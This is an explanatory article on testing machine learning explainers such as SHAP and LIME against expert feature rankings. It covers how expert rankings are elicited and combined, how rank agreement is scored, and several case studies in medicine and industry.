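# Expert feature rankings as a test of machine learning explanations

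## What explainers produce and why they are hard to check

The more accurate kinds of machine learning model are usually too complicated for anyone to tell, by looking inside, which inputs led to a prediction. Explainers are methods that try to show this by giving each input a score for how much it mattered. Doctors or lenders may use these scores to decide whether to trust a model, so it matters whether the scores are right. One way to check is to ask experts, such as cardiologists for a model that reads heart traces, to rank the inputs by how much they ought to matter, and then see how closely the explainer's ranking agrees with this expert ranking.

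### Three explainers and one small model

Suppose a clinic scores diabetes risk with a model that has three features (input variables): blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age. The score is a weighted sum with made-up weights, 0.02 × glucose + 0.05 × BMI + 0.01 × age. The clinic's average patient has a glucose reading of 120, a BMI of 32 and an age of 33, and scores 4.33. A 53-year-old with a glucose reading of 160 and a BMI of 30 scores 5.23.

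A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the predicted value of 5.23. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, usually as a single ranked list of features.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a local method. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features arrive one at a time, each arrival changes the expected prediction, and a feature's SHAP value is its average change over every possible order of arrival. For a weighted sum of independent features all that averaging collapses into

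SHAP value = weight × (this patient's value − average value)

The 53-year-old gets 0.8 for glucose, −0.1 for BMI and 0.2 for age. These add up to 0.9, exactly the gap between this patient's score and the average score.

The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 for a person with only fever or only cough, 2 for a person with both and 0 for a person with neither. For a person with both, adding fever first raises the score by 5, and adding it after cough lowers the score by 3. Fever's SHAP value is the average of these changes, 1, and by symmetry so is cough's. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features, so for most large models the software has to estimate the average by sampling.

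LIME goes about it differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of the input, collecting the model's prediction for each, and fitting a simple linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. If f is the real model, g the simple one, z an altered copy and π(z) its closeness to the original, LIME looks for the g that makes

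Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, with a penalty for using too many features. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the clinic's model, with the features left in their own units, the fit would more or less return the weights themselves: 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01.

For the same patient, SHAP ranks glucose first and LIME ranks BMI first, and neither ranking is wrong about the model. The SHAP value measures how far this patient's glucose moved the score from the average. The LIME coefficient measures how fast the score would change per unit of glucose, so it depends on the units, which LIME software commonly rescales.

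Permutation importance is global from the start. It goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one feature among the patients, so that everyone gets somebody else's glucose reading, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio:

model reliance = error with the feature shuffled ÷ error with the feature intact

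A value of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles without it. The ratio's name is also useful as a broader term for how much a trained model's output actually depends on each feature, however that is measured.

Local values can also build a global ranking. The usual recipe, set out in the lecture slides SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP*, averages the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all n observations:

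importance of a feature = (1/n) × Σ |SHAP value|

The absolute value is necessary because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel, and in a weighted sum like the clinic's they would cancel to zero. But the resulting ranking no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues instead take the square root of the summed absolute weights, which gives the same order of features.

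Averaging SHAP values over patients can hide which features mattered for each one. Suppose a second patient, aged 28, has a glucose reading of 118 and a BMI of 46, with SHAP values of −0.04 for glucose, 0.70 for BMI and −0.05 for age. Over the two patients, glucose averages 0.42 and BMI 0.40, so glucose ranks first globally even though it barely affected the second patient's score. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports the same effect in a model of death risk trained on 14,407 people and 79 features, where some medical measurements of low global importance were extremely important for particular individuals.

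The two global rankings also differ in that average SHAP values use only the model's predictions, while permutation importance requires the true outcomes too. If a model relies heavily on a feature that doesn't help predict the outcome, that feature will have a large average SHAP value, but its permutation importance on new data may be close to zero.

### The same model, different answers

The toy model yielded two rankings for one patient, and practitioners see similar conflicts in their daily work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers. Of these, 21 had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features were different, were in a different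 order, or had opposite signs. For example, a past bankruptcy might count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The team then measured disagreement among six explainers on four datasets. One dataset, from the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, describes 4,937 defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explainers produced negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders. Agreement was generally lower on credit data with twenty features. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels from the model's gradients had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners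 how they settle such conflicts, 86% of the responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a loan-default model built on 32,581 applications. The two explainers shared eight of their top ten features, but their orderings had a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) of 0.43, which Pratama and Tseng could not distinguish from chance. They explained 100 applicants with SHAP and 50 with LIME, so the difference in samples may account for part of the disagreement.

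Some disagreement is noise. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found it 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeat runs than SHAP. Patel also varied how one feature, age, entered the model by sorting it into bands. SHAP's values for age shifted by more than their noise in all six conditions tested, but the feature rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979. Rankings therefore seem more stable than the values they are based on, which is mildly good news for anyone who compares rankings.

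Most of the remaining disagreement between explainers arises, as in the clinic, because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that popular explainers often compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". On this view, a disagreement is evidence about the explainers only if they share settings such as the reference input and the way of perturbing features.

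Some importance scores are flawed. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed that, with popular scoring methods for tree-based models, a feature's score could fall when the model was changed to give that feature more impact. A user who saw only the ranking could not have noticed this.

### No answer key

To say which of two explainers is right, one needs to know what the model relied on. Anybody can read this from the weights in the clinic's weighted sum, but nobody can read it from those of a neural network, which is why people wanted an explainer. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whom a small network classed as diabetic. Four explainers gave four different accounts. SHAP counted the patient's BMI as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients, a method that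 accumulates the network's gradients between a reference input and the real one, counted it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor can say that a high BMI goes with diabetes, but there is no authoritative source for checking whether this network used BMI that way for this patient.

The data also cannot show whether an explanation is correct. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models may predict almost equally well while relying on entirely different features, so a correct explanation of one model can be wrong for another trained on the same patients. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the common Python library scikit-learn, similarly warns that the score reflects how important a feature is for a particular model, not its intrinsic predictive value.

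Many published papers avoid the difficulty by not evaluating their explanations. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical task, used an explainer on it and described the result as explainable or interpretable. They counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study, yet 152 of the papers (81%) had none. Evaluation was more common in papers that proposed a new explanation method (16 of 49) than in papers that used SHAP off the shelf (10 of 102). The sample was limited to open-access papers that cited SHAP or LIME, and only one author read the full texts, but the majority without an evaluation is large enough that a good many misclassified papers would not overturn it.

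People who invent explainers are under more pressure to test them, but their tests are often thin too. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers 312 papers that introduced a method. Drawing on that survey, Rawal and colleagues report that one in three papers relied on purely anecdotal evaluation and one in seven included a user study. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation. These counts use different definitions, so they can't be compared to show a trend.

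### Domain knowledge as a stand-in

When the correct explanation is unknown, domain knowledge may be able to take its place. Physicians know which measurements bear on a disease, so an explainer that ranks those measurements highest appears to work, and one that ranks the patient's ID number highest appears broken. Other researchers test explainers on models simple enough to read, or use deletion tests, which replace the top-ranked features and measure how much the output changes. Some use synthetic data in which they chose the important features beforehand, as Overschie (2021) does in *A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* and Islam, Weber and colleagues do in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*.

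The appeal to domain knowledge dates back to LIME, where Ribeiro and colleagues expected users to compare an explanation with their prior knowledge and then accept or reject the model's prediction. Overschie likewise remarks that an expert who knows a heavily weighted feature to be worthless can detect a faulty model. Both uses assume that the explanation correctly describes what the model did. The expert-ranking test instead uses domain knowledge to judge the explainer, which only makes sense if the model itself is more or less sound.

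Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans. An explanation can have one without the other. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier deliberately trained on a skewed set of photographs told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, which correctly explained the classifier even though snow is an absurd way to recognise a wolf. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the opposite case, in which a judge reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score and believes it shows how the model actually reached the score.

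Writers on explainers mostly use "reliable" to mean faithful. Krishna and colleagues, for instance, call it critical that explanations be reliable, then go straight on to measures of how faithfully an explanation mimics the model. Mainali and Weber mostly use the word this way too, but they also report that an earlier study showed the "unreliability" of three explainers by finding their output unhelpful in an evaluation with human experts. This is a different sense of the word, because an unhelpful explanation may still describe the model accurately.

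The SHAP papers contain the best-known example of conflating plausibility with faithfulness. To support their method, Lundberg and Lee asked crowd workers to divide the credit for the outputs of simple models, including the fever-and-cough score, and found that the answers agreed with SHAP much more than with rival methods. The 2019 paper lists a match with "human intuition" in 12 such scenarios among the method's improvements, alongside its results on 21 computed metrics. Jacovi and Goldberg name the 2017 paper as an example of the conflation. The criticism is partly fair, because agreement about how to share credit is agreement about what seems reasonable. But Lundberg and Lee stated their assumption that good explanations should match those of humans "who understand that model", and their participants were judging rules simple enough to understand. A cardiologist who ranks the features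 of a heart trace has usually never seen the network's rule and answers from what she knows about hearts.

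## How an expert ranking is obtained

Experts rarely have a ranked list of features ready, so someone has to choose the experts, decide which features to include, word the question, collect the answers and merge them into one ranking. Each step can change where a feature ranks.

### What "important" means

The wording of the question probably matters most, because "important" can refer to a diagnosis, a prediction or a model. If a doctor in the diabetes clinic is asked which features are important for diagnosing the disease, they will put blood glucose first, since doctors define diabetes by it, and may leave out age. If asked which features are important for predicting who will develop diabetes, they will include age and BMI. A feature's importance in the clinic's model depends on the model's weights.

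Surveys usually ask experts about the disease rather than the model, so an expert's ranking can differ from an explainer's even when both are correct. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* describes CLOUT, a family of neural networks that predict deaths among intensive care patients. The networks gave high risk scores to patients prescribed a scopolamine patch, which doctors use to reduce airway secretions in people who are already dying. The patch predicts death without causing it, so a physician rating its "clinical relevance" could defend a very low or a very high score.

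O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, advises defining the question exactly before anyone answers it, since experts may otherwise interpret it differently from one another and from what the organisers intended. He writes about turning expert opinion on an unknown number into a probability distribution, but the advice applies just as well to rankings.

### Choosing the experts and the features

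O'Hagan recommends a discussion panel of about four to eight experts. That is usually enough to cover the range of opinion in a field, and more people prolong the discussion without adding much. He also advises against inviting anyone likely to defer to another member. Panels that judge features for explainers often have only three to five members, so one unusual expert can change the result substantially.

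*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does.

The list of features usually comes from the columns of the dataset, so experts can't nominate anything the hospital didn't record. For *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built a model from hospital records and dropped every feature with more than 30% of its values missing. This removed blood gas readings and procalcitonin (a marker of bacterial infection), although they considered both clinically relevant.

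How the list groups features can also affect the ranking. O'Hagan describes an experiment in which people assigned probabilities to the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers merged several of the reasons into "all other problems", people gave higher probabilities to the reasons still named. Similarly, experts dividing importance among features may well give more to the other features if the list has one entry for blood pressure instead of three.

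### Forms of answer

The easiest source to use is a textbook or guideline. The guidelines that Liu and colleagues cite recommend intensive care for a child with pneumonia who needs ventilation, has low blood pressure or has low oxygen saturation. These criteria are unranked, like the rules in cardiology textbooks for reading a heart trace, so an explainer that puts them at the top in any order matches the guideline perfectly. A guideline doesn't depend on who joined a panel, but it gives no information about the features it leaves out.

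Experts can score every feature on a rating scale, such as 1 to 5. This is quick, but experts who agree about a feature may still score it differently, and an expert can give half the features a 5. A full ordering avoids both problems because the expert must place each feature above or below every other. But 20 features make 190 pairs, and an expert with firm views about the top five may order the rest almost at random.

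Experts can also rate features for a single case, as reviewers of sanctions alerts and suspected fraud have done. This suits local explanations, but it takes much longer, and the results can differ greatly from those for a whole population. In the CLOUT study, five physicians scored 30 features from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance. For the 12 features that came from one patient's record, the best network's importance scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the physicians' scores. For the 18 features chosen from the population-level ranking, the correlations were −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for medications and −0.37 for laboratory results.

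The researchers explain that many serious diseases are rare. A physician who gives such a disease a 5 is presumably thinking of a patient who has it, while a global ranking averages over thousands who don't. The two sets also contained different features, which may account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who compares a global explainer ranking with expert scores should say whether a rare but deadly condition ought to count as important.

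### Keeping the model's answer out of sight

Anchoring is the tendency of people who have just seen a number to give answers close to it. O'Hagan demonstrated it on his training courses by asking for the probability that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that there were more than 8 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. This pattern held in all ten courses, except for a single reversal in one of them.

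An expert who sees the explainer's ranking before giving her own is in the same position. To avoid this, the CLOUT researchers drew features from the top, middle and bottom of the network's ranking, shuffled them, and told the physicians neither the ranking nor the purpose of the exercise. Because the sample included features the network ranked low, the physicians could judge those features important, as well as judge high-ranked features unimportant.

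Other studies show experts the finished explanation and ask them to rate it. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, had two radiologists score explanations of ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from expert opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). No explanation received a 3, so seeing the explanation first doesn't guarantee a favourable score. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper treats these scores as only a preliminary indication because the panel was small and came from one institution. Neither design produces an expert ranking, and a favourable score may partly reflect how reasonable an explanation looks once an expert has read it.

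Experts also give more weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, such as a recent or dramatic case. O'Hagan prefers to counter this by giving every expert the same dossier of evidence beforehand. That would be easy to do for feature rankings.

### Combining the answers

Experts can discuss the features until they agree on one ranking, or they can rank them separately and have a formula combine the results. Discussion lets them share knowledge, but junior members may defer to senior ones, and the wish for consensus can make a group overconfident. A formula avoids these pressures, but it may produce a ranking that no single expert believes. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which of the leading procedures is most accurate, because the necessary experiments with real experts have seemed impractical.

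The formula can decide which feature comes first. Suppose three doctors rank four features for diabetes risk:

| Feature | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C | Sum of ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.00 |
| BMI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Age | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3.00 |
| Blood pressure | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 |

BMI has the best mean rank, but glucose has more first places, by two to one. If each doctor votes for two features, BMI wins again, by three votes to two. An explainer that ranks glucose first would therefore match the experts' top feature under only one of these three methods, counting first places.

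Before combining rankings at all, it makes sense to check how far the experts agree. The usual measure is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the rankings are identical. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, gives the formula for p judges and n objects:

W = 12S ÷ (p² × (n³ − n))

Here S measures the spread of the rank sums. The average sum in the table is 7.5, so S is (6 − 7.5)² + (5 − 7.5)² + (9 − 7.5)² + (10 − 7.5)², or 17. With three doctors and four features, W = 12 × 17 ÷ (9 × 60) = 0.38. A longer version of the formula corrects for ties, which are common with rating scales.

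A W of 0.38 may look like moderate agreement, but here it is close to none. Legendre shows that W depends directly on r, the average rank correlation between pairs of judges:

W = ((p − 1) × r + 1) ÷ p

If the doctors' rankings were unrelated, r would be about 0 and W about 0.33 (0.20 for a panel of five). In the table, r is 0.07 and W is 0.38. Three doctors ranking four features at random would reach a W at least that high about 45% of the time. Most of the disagreement comes from Doctor C. Without her, W is 0.90.

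Legendre recommends a permutation test for small panels, because the standard chi-squared test too often misses real agreement among a few judges. The analyst shuffles each judge's ranks independently, recalculates W, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled ranks give a W at least as high as the original. Shuffling only one judge's ranks tests whether that judge agrees with the others. Legendre also warns that W makes sense only if all the judges are assessing the same property. If one doctor has diagnosis in mind and another has prediction, a low W may reflect a badly worded question.

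The CLOUT panel shows how much one expert can affect the result. The average correlation between pairs of physicians was 0.71, but individual pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. One physician gave low scores to a lactulose enema and to encephalopathy (a disorder of the brain), which the other four considered highly relevant. With the network unchanged, leaving this physician out raised its average correlation with the panel from 0.58 to 0.68. Averaging all five physicians' scores before comparing them with the same network gave a correlation of 0.64.

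The CLOUT researchers found no statistically significant difference between 0.58 and 0.71, and took this as strong support for the network's risk factors. But a study with five physicians and 12 features could easily miss a fairly large difference.

### Children with pneumonia

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict which children admitted with pneumonia would need intensive care within 24 hours. Their data covered 8,464 admissions to a Taiwanese hospital, of which 1,166 ended in death or early transfer to intensive care. The best model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used up to 41 features. Its area under the curve was 0.987, where 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 is chance.

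Three paediatricians specialising in infectious diseases, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years' experience, rated the features on a 5-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings, sorted the features by average and compared the list with the SHAP ranking. The physicians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. SHAP's top five were lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. Only cardiovascular disease is in both top fives, and the two top tens share two more features, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure.

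This overlap is roughly what one would expect if the physicians' ratings had nothing to do with the SHAP ranking. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 41 features would share 2.4 features on average, and three or more about 46% of the time. Two random top fives would share at least one feature about half the time. Liu and colleagues nevertheless took the overlap as support for the model, writing that its explainability "further validates" the approach and that the comparison helped protect it from the charge of being a black box.

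The ratings were also too coarse to support an exact top ten. If three physicians each rate a feature with a whole number from 1 to 5, their average can take only 13 values, so many of the 41 features must have tied. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers broke ties or give a figure for how closely the physicians agreed.

The physicians rated immunodeficiency among the greatest risks, but it had very little importance in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors already manage immunocompromised children proactively, which makes an early transfer less likely. If so, the physicians were right that the condition is dangerous, but it did little to predict transfers in this hospital's records, and SHAP correctly showed that the model hardly used it. An agreement score would still count this disagreement as an error by SHAP.

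### Thyroid disease

In *Analysis and interpretability of machine learning models to classify thyroid disease*, Akter and Mustafa (2024) obtained their expert ranking in two rounds. Their model, built with the tree-based method XGBoost, classified thyroid disease with 99.1% accuracy. The dataset had 20 usable features and 6,916 records, only 250 of them positive.

In the first round of face-to-face interviews, five Bangladeshi doctors picked the features they considered relevant. Akter and Mustafa counted the votes and sorted the features into three tiers. Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) and the hormone T3 each received all five votes and formed the top tier. Nine features with three or four votes formed the middle tier, and nine with one or two votes formed the bottom tier.

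The doctors agreed less than the tiers suggest. They agreed completely on the two hormones but much less on everything else. Each doctor picked between 9 and 14 features, and every feature on the list, even lithium, got at least one vote. Akter and Mustafa didn't calculate Kendall's W, but their published votes give a value of 0.34 after correction for ties. For five doctors, this corresponds to an average pairwise correlation of only about 0.18.

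In the second round, the researchers sent a questionnaire to more than 100 doctors and final-year medical students, and 30 replied. For each feature, respondents said whether they considered it when diagnosing or predicting thyroid disease, which merges two different questions, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Akter and Mustafa gave 3 points for a rating of 4 or 5 (high), 2 for a 3 (medium) and 1 for anything lower (low), then added up each feature's points. TSH, with 23 high, 4 medium and 3 low ratings, scored 80. The published ranking doesn't quite follow these totals, as lithium has the lowest, 37, but is ranked 18th out of 20.

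The experts' ranking largely matched the one from SHAP and Shapash, a tool for displaying feature contributions. TSH and T3 came first and second in both, and 18 of the 20 features fell into the same tier. The exceptions were goitre and radioactive iodine treatment, which the experts considered moderately important but the tools ranked low.

The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.77 over all 20 features, which seems high, but it is only about −0.1 within the seven features in the explainers' middle tier and within the eleven in their bottom tier. The two lists match on which features belong near the top, in the middle and near the bottom, but not on the order within the middle and bottom tiers. Much of the agreement therefore depends on where the researchers drew the lines between tiers, and they don't say how they drew them for the explainers.

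Akter and Mustafa call the expert answers "ground truth" and conclude that the survey validated the explainers' output. They suggest the mismatches may come from shortcomings in the explainers or from differences between the foreign patients in the data and the Bangladeshi respondents. It is also possible that XGBoost made little use of goitre, in which case a low rank was correct.

### Tissue paper

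The third study, *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, used the experts' answers to choose between explainers. Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi trained neural networks on more than 650 records from Koerber Tissue, a company that makes machines for producing tissue paper. The networks predicted whether the finished paper's bulk would be low, medium or high, and did the same for its resistance.

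Process experts and data analysts met and agreed to rate each feature low, medium or high according to how "critical and informative" it could be for recognising the paper's bulk or resistance. This is a question about prediction, which data analysts are better placed to answer than most experts. For both properties, the group rated the type of product, the number of layers and whether the raw paper was structured as high. They rated the strength of the raw paper medium for resistance and low for bulk. W can't be calculated because the group gave one joint answer instead of separate ones.

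The researchers compared SHAP with their own explainer, BoCSoR. BoCSoR takes cases near the border between two predicted classes and counts how often changing a single feature moves a case across. To score each explainer, they divided its ranking into levels of the same sizes as the experts' levels. For example, the experts had rated three features high for bulk, so the explainer's top three also counted as high. The score was the share of features that the explainer put at the same level as the experts did.

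BoCSoR matched the experts better than SHAP in most comparisons, though SHAP did better for one of the three classes of bulk. Because there are only three levels, a random ordering would get about 36% of the features right for bulk and 38% for resistance, so only scores well above these figures are good evidence of agreement with the experts.

Alfeo and colleagues conclude that BoCSoR provides "more accurate feature importance", but they measured agreement with the experts' expectations, which the networks may not have met. Both explainers scored somewhat lower on resistance, which the researchers partly attribute to the network's weaker performance on that task. If so, the score depends on the quality of the model as well as on the explainer.

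### Rankings from language models

Interviewing experts is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to ask language models the same questions. *LLM-Select* (2024) tested three ways of using a language model to pick useful features for training other models. The language model scored each feature separately between 0 and 1, ranked the whole list, or chose features one after another in a dialogue. The scores correlated with SHAP and other importance measures, generally more strongly for larger language models.

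*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) prompts a language model to act as an expert statistician and estimate each feature's regression coefficient, with a standard deviation to express its uncertainty and a one-sentence reason. This is more precise than asking how important a feature is, because a coefficient has a direction and a size, and standardising the features puts all the coefficients in the same units. The stated uncertainty may be unreliable, however. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models are systematically overconfident, and in its own tests they did well on familiar topics but struggled with specialised health data.

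Rankings from language models have so far agreed only partly with those from explainers. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's ranking of 18 clinical features with SHAP's ranking for a model that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. The rank correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 depending on the prompt, and only the highest value was statistically significant. Eighteen features are too few to show reliably that one prompt was better than another.

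*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examined credit risk and found that language models could pick out some of the features SHAP ranked highly but did not reproduce the full order. Worked examples in the prompt helped when the credit model was a logistic regression, but Kendall's tau stayed below 0.4. If the examples reveal how the credit model behaves, the language model's ranking no longer comes from general knowledge and can't serve as an independent expert ranking.

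A better design separates the question of which features matter in the world from the question of which features matter to the model. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for chronic kidney disease, compares language models' priorities with both SHAP rankings from a separately trained model and known epidemiological risk factors. If a language model's priorities match the risk factors but not the SHAP ranking, it may have more information about kidney disease than about the separately trained model.

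Twenty answers from one language model all come from the same training data, so a high W among them would mostly show that the model is consistent, not that a panel of twenty agrees. Different models are less alike, but they have probably been trained on many of the same textbooks, and perhaps on published SHAP rankings for well-known datasets. The same caution applies when a language model drafts the criteria for judging an explanation.

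Researchers also need to record the exact version of each model they ask. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) collected estimates from six models by three providers, each with and without extended reasoning, but recorded only the model families, not the dated versions. The answers are still stored, but nobody can reproduce them by asking the same models again.

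## How agreement between two rankings is scored

Researchers use several common scores to measure how closely an explainer's ranking matches the experts' ranking. The choice of score can change which of two explainers appears to match the experts better.

Suppose experts rank five features in the order ABCDE. One explainer returns ABCED, which swaps the last two features. A second returns BACDE, which swaps the first two. A third returns EABCD, which moves E to the top and leaves the others in order. A fourth returns ADEBC.

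### Scores for the whole ranking

Kendall's distance is the number of pairs of features that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It also equals the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Since n features make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, dividing by that number gives a score from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical):

tau = 1 − 2 × distance ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Compared with the ranking ABCDE, ABCED has one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so its distance is 1 and its tau is 0.8. EABCD puts E ahead of four features it should follow, so its distance is 4 and its tau is 0.2. Some papers instead report the share of pairs in the same order, which Krishna and colleagues call pairwise rank agreement. For EABCD that share is 0.6, which looks much better than 0.2 but carries the same information, since tau is twice the share minus 1.

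Spearman's two measures use the distance each feature has moved. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks, then

footrule = Σ |d|

rho = 1 − 6 × Σ d² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

The footrule is a distance, with a maximum of 12 for five features, while rho runs from −1 to 1 like tau. ABCED has a footrule of 2 and a rho of 0.9. In EABCD, E has moved four places and the other features one place each, so the footrule is 8, Σ d² is 20 and rho is 0. ADEBC has the same Kendall distance and footrule as EABCD, but its rho is higher, at 0.2, because no feature has moved more than two places and squaring gives large moves more weight.

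The footrule is always between one and two times Kendall's distance, a result known as the Diaconis–Graham inequality. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) shows that versions of the two measures for short lists also stay within constant multiples of each other. A study's choice between the two measures therefore matters less than whether it scores the whole ranking or only the top.

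None of these measures accounts for where in the ranking an error occurs. Compared with ABCDE, the rankings ABCED and BACDE get identical scores on all of them, although the second has the wrong feature in first place. Kumar and Vassilvitskii object to this for search engines in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, because a mistake among the first results should be penalized more than one further down. The objection is at least as strong for expert rankings, whose lower places may be almost random.

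Ranks also discard the sizes of the importance values, and Overschie points out that these sizes carry more information than the ranks do. In the diabetes clinic, SHAP values averaged over two patients were 0.42 for glucose, 0.40 for BMI and about 0.13 for age. Swapping glucose with BMI lowers the agreement score as much as swapping BMI with age, though the gap between glucose and BMI is small enough that sampling noise could erase it.

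### Scores for the top of the ranking

Many studies compare only the k most important features. The simplest score, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is

top-k overlap = number of shared features ÷ k

Jaccard similarity divides by the number of features that appear in either list:

Jaccard = shared ÷ (2k − shared)

EABCD shares two of the experts' top three, for an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. ADEBC shares only A, for an overlap of 0.33 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.2. So EABCD scores higher on both measures, but ADEBC scores higher on rho, and the two tie on tau.

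When both lists have the same length, overlap and Jaccard always rank explainers in the same order, but Jaccard scores partial matches lower. Two top-ten lists that share three features have an overlap of 0.30 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.18.

Overlap does not depend on order within the list. Fagin and colleagues note that, by this measure, two top tens would be "very close" even if one were the reverse of the other. Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. EABCD scores zero on rank agreement for every k, because moving E to the front shifts every other feature down by one.

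Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a compromise. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for search results, where the lists may be incomplete, may share only some items, and matter most at the top. It calculates the overlap of the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, then adds these up with shrinking weights:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (overlap of the top d)

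The analyst chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few places. Because the weights are meant for lists that could go on forever, two identical lists of n features score only 1 − pⁿ. With five features and a p of 0.9, that is 0.41. Dividing by 1 − pⁿ restores a maximum of 1, as in this table:

| Explainer ranking | Kendall distance | tau | rho | Footrule | Top-3 overlap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
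|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCED | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| BACDE | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| EABCD | 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| ADEBC | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

RBO gives different scores to the two rankings that tau scored the same. But with a p of 0.5, it scores ADEBC, which has only the first feature in the right place, higher than BACDE, which only swaps the first two. With a p of 0.9, BACDE scores higher. The right p depends on how much the first place matters to whoever uses the explanation, so it can't be determined from the data.

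Such reversals also occur with real explanations. Rafferty and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and RISE on 56 mammograms. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes. LIME and RISE had the highest overlap among the most important pixels, averaging 28%, compared with 25% for LIME and SHAP. But LIME and SHAP were the closest pair when scored by tau and RBO.

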